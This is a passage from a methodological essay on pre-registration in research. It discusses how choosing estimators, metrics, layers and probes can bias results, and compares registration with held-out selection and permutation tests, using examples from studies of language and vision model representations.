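Maziarz uses the word *pre-hacking* for a different problem, which arises even if every team registers honestly before seeing any data. Journals favour novel results, so teams have a reason to register designs that differ from those in the literature and are likely to give different answers. The field will then accumulate conflicting findings even when each team follows its plan exactly.

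A researcher can often predict how the choice of estimator will affect the result. In Maziarz's example, a researcher who suspects that the effect is largest among outliers can register least squares to fit a line, because it gives outliers more weight than least absolute deviations does. Similarly, a researcher who wants a low dimension estimate can register maximum likelihood with a large neighbourhood, because published tests show that it gives low estimates.

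Suppose 20 teams each register a different unbiased estimator and run it on their own data. Every team's error bar is valid. If people then cite only the lowest result, it is on average 1.87 standard errors too low. A reader who finds all 20 registrations can average the results and remove this bias. If the estimators have different offsets, though, the average depends on which estimators the teams thought would get them published. Maziarz is right that registration can't fix that.

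Journals could reduce the problem by asking every study of a given quantity to report the estimate from one standard estimator, along with any from a new one. Readers could then compare studies without wondering whether a new result came from the model or from the choice of estimator.

### Exploring before registering

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering a plan in two parts, which leaves room for the discoveries that some researchers say a fixed plan prevents. Before training any model, the researcher registers the question, outcome, data, metrics and baselines. They can then try many models on the training and validation data, and they register the chosen one before opening the test data.

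Predicting how often people will share a social media post shows why the metric should be chosen in advance. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who could pick the metric afterwards could make the same problem look solved or difficult.

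Hofman and colleagues also interviewed machine-learning researchers who had tried the template on a practice problem, and concluded that several of them might have produced biased results without it. The interviews suggest that practitioners can use the template in ordinary work, though they can't measure how much bias it prevents.

Shi and colleagues' reply to Gröger and colleagues is a good example of exploration followed by registration. In a first set of 29 model pairs, they noticed that neighbour overlap stayed nearly constant if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. They then registered a numerical tolerance for this pattern and tested it on 15 new pairs, in which models specialised in representing sentences replaced the language models. All 15 pairs were within the tolerance.

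The exploration had also shaped the prediction they registered. The pattern was weaker for a single nearest neighbour, so they limited the test to 10 and 100 neighbours. When they later included the single neighbour, only five of the 15 pairs stayed within the tolerance. The confirmed finding therefore holds for 10 to 100 neighbours but not for one.

Researchers can lose much more by fixing a layer in advance than by fixing an estimator of one quantity. Shi and colleagues had registered the middle layer of each vision model. In an exploratory follow-up, they used the last layer instead, and the overlap with the sentence models rose for all 15 pairs, by a median factor of 4.3. They would have missed this if they had used only the registered layer. They reported the result as exploratory, and another study can now register the last layer.

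### When another remedy is better

Fresh data are often easy to get in work on language models, which makes held-out selection attractive. A researcher can choose a probe on one sample of text and score it on a second sample of the same size, so the score is as precise as it would be for a probe fixed in advance. If some probes have lower expected losses than others, the first sample helps to find a good one, so held-out selection is better than registering a single probe blindly.

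When estimating a quantity directly, choosing the estimator that gives the lowest result on one sample and rerunning it on a fresh sample can be worse than choosing at random. In the two-rung example with offsets of 0 and −0.5, this procedure gives an average error of −0.32, compared with −0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for registering the unbiased rung. Because a lower dimension estimate doesn't indicate a better estimator in the way that a lower loss indicates a better probe, researchers should choose a dimension estimator by its accuracy on artificial data.

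When data are easy to obtain, a researcher can also repeat the whole procedure. If they run held-out selection on five fresh samples and publish only the lowest score, the selection bias returns in full. Hofman and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers adjust a model after seeing its test score and then test it again. Researchers can prevent this by writing a short plan that names the final sample and commits them to using it only once.

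Fixing the estimator in advance has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. In a study of famous athletes, for example, the number of possible participants is limited. Held-out selection has to divide them between choosing the estimator and scoring it, while an estimator fixed in advance can use them all.

A researcher who only wants to know whether any layer contains a signal doesn't need to choose the layer in advance. They can use a permutation test that repeats the search over layers for each permutation, and still find where the signal is strongest. A plan is useful for the choices that the test doesn't repeat, such as the clipping of extreme activations in Brzezinka's study.

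A researcher may also have no good reason to prefer one setting to another, even after testing them on artificial data. Registering one at random would give a valid error bar but would hide the disagreement between settings. It is better to register the whole grid of settings and the method for summarising the results, as Mahale did for circuits.

Statistical corrections, including averaging the rungs, are most useful when the researcher has already seen the results and can't collect more data.
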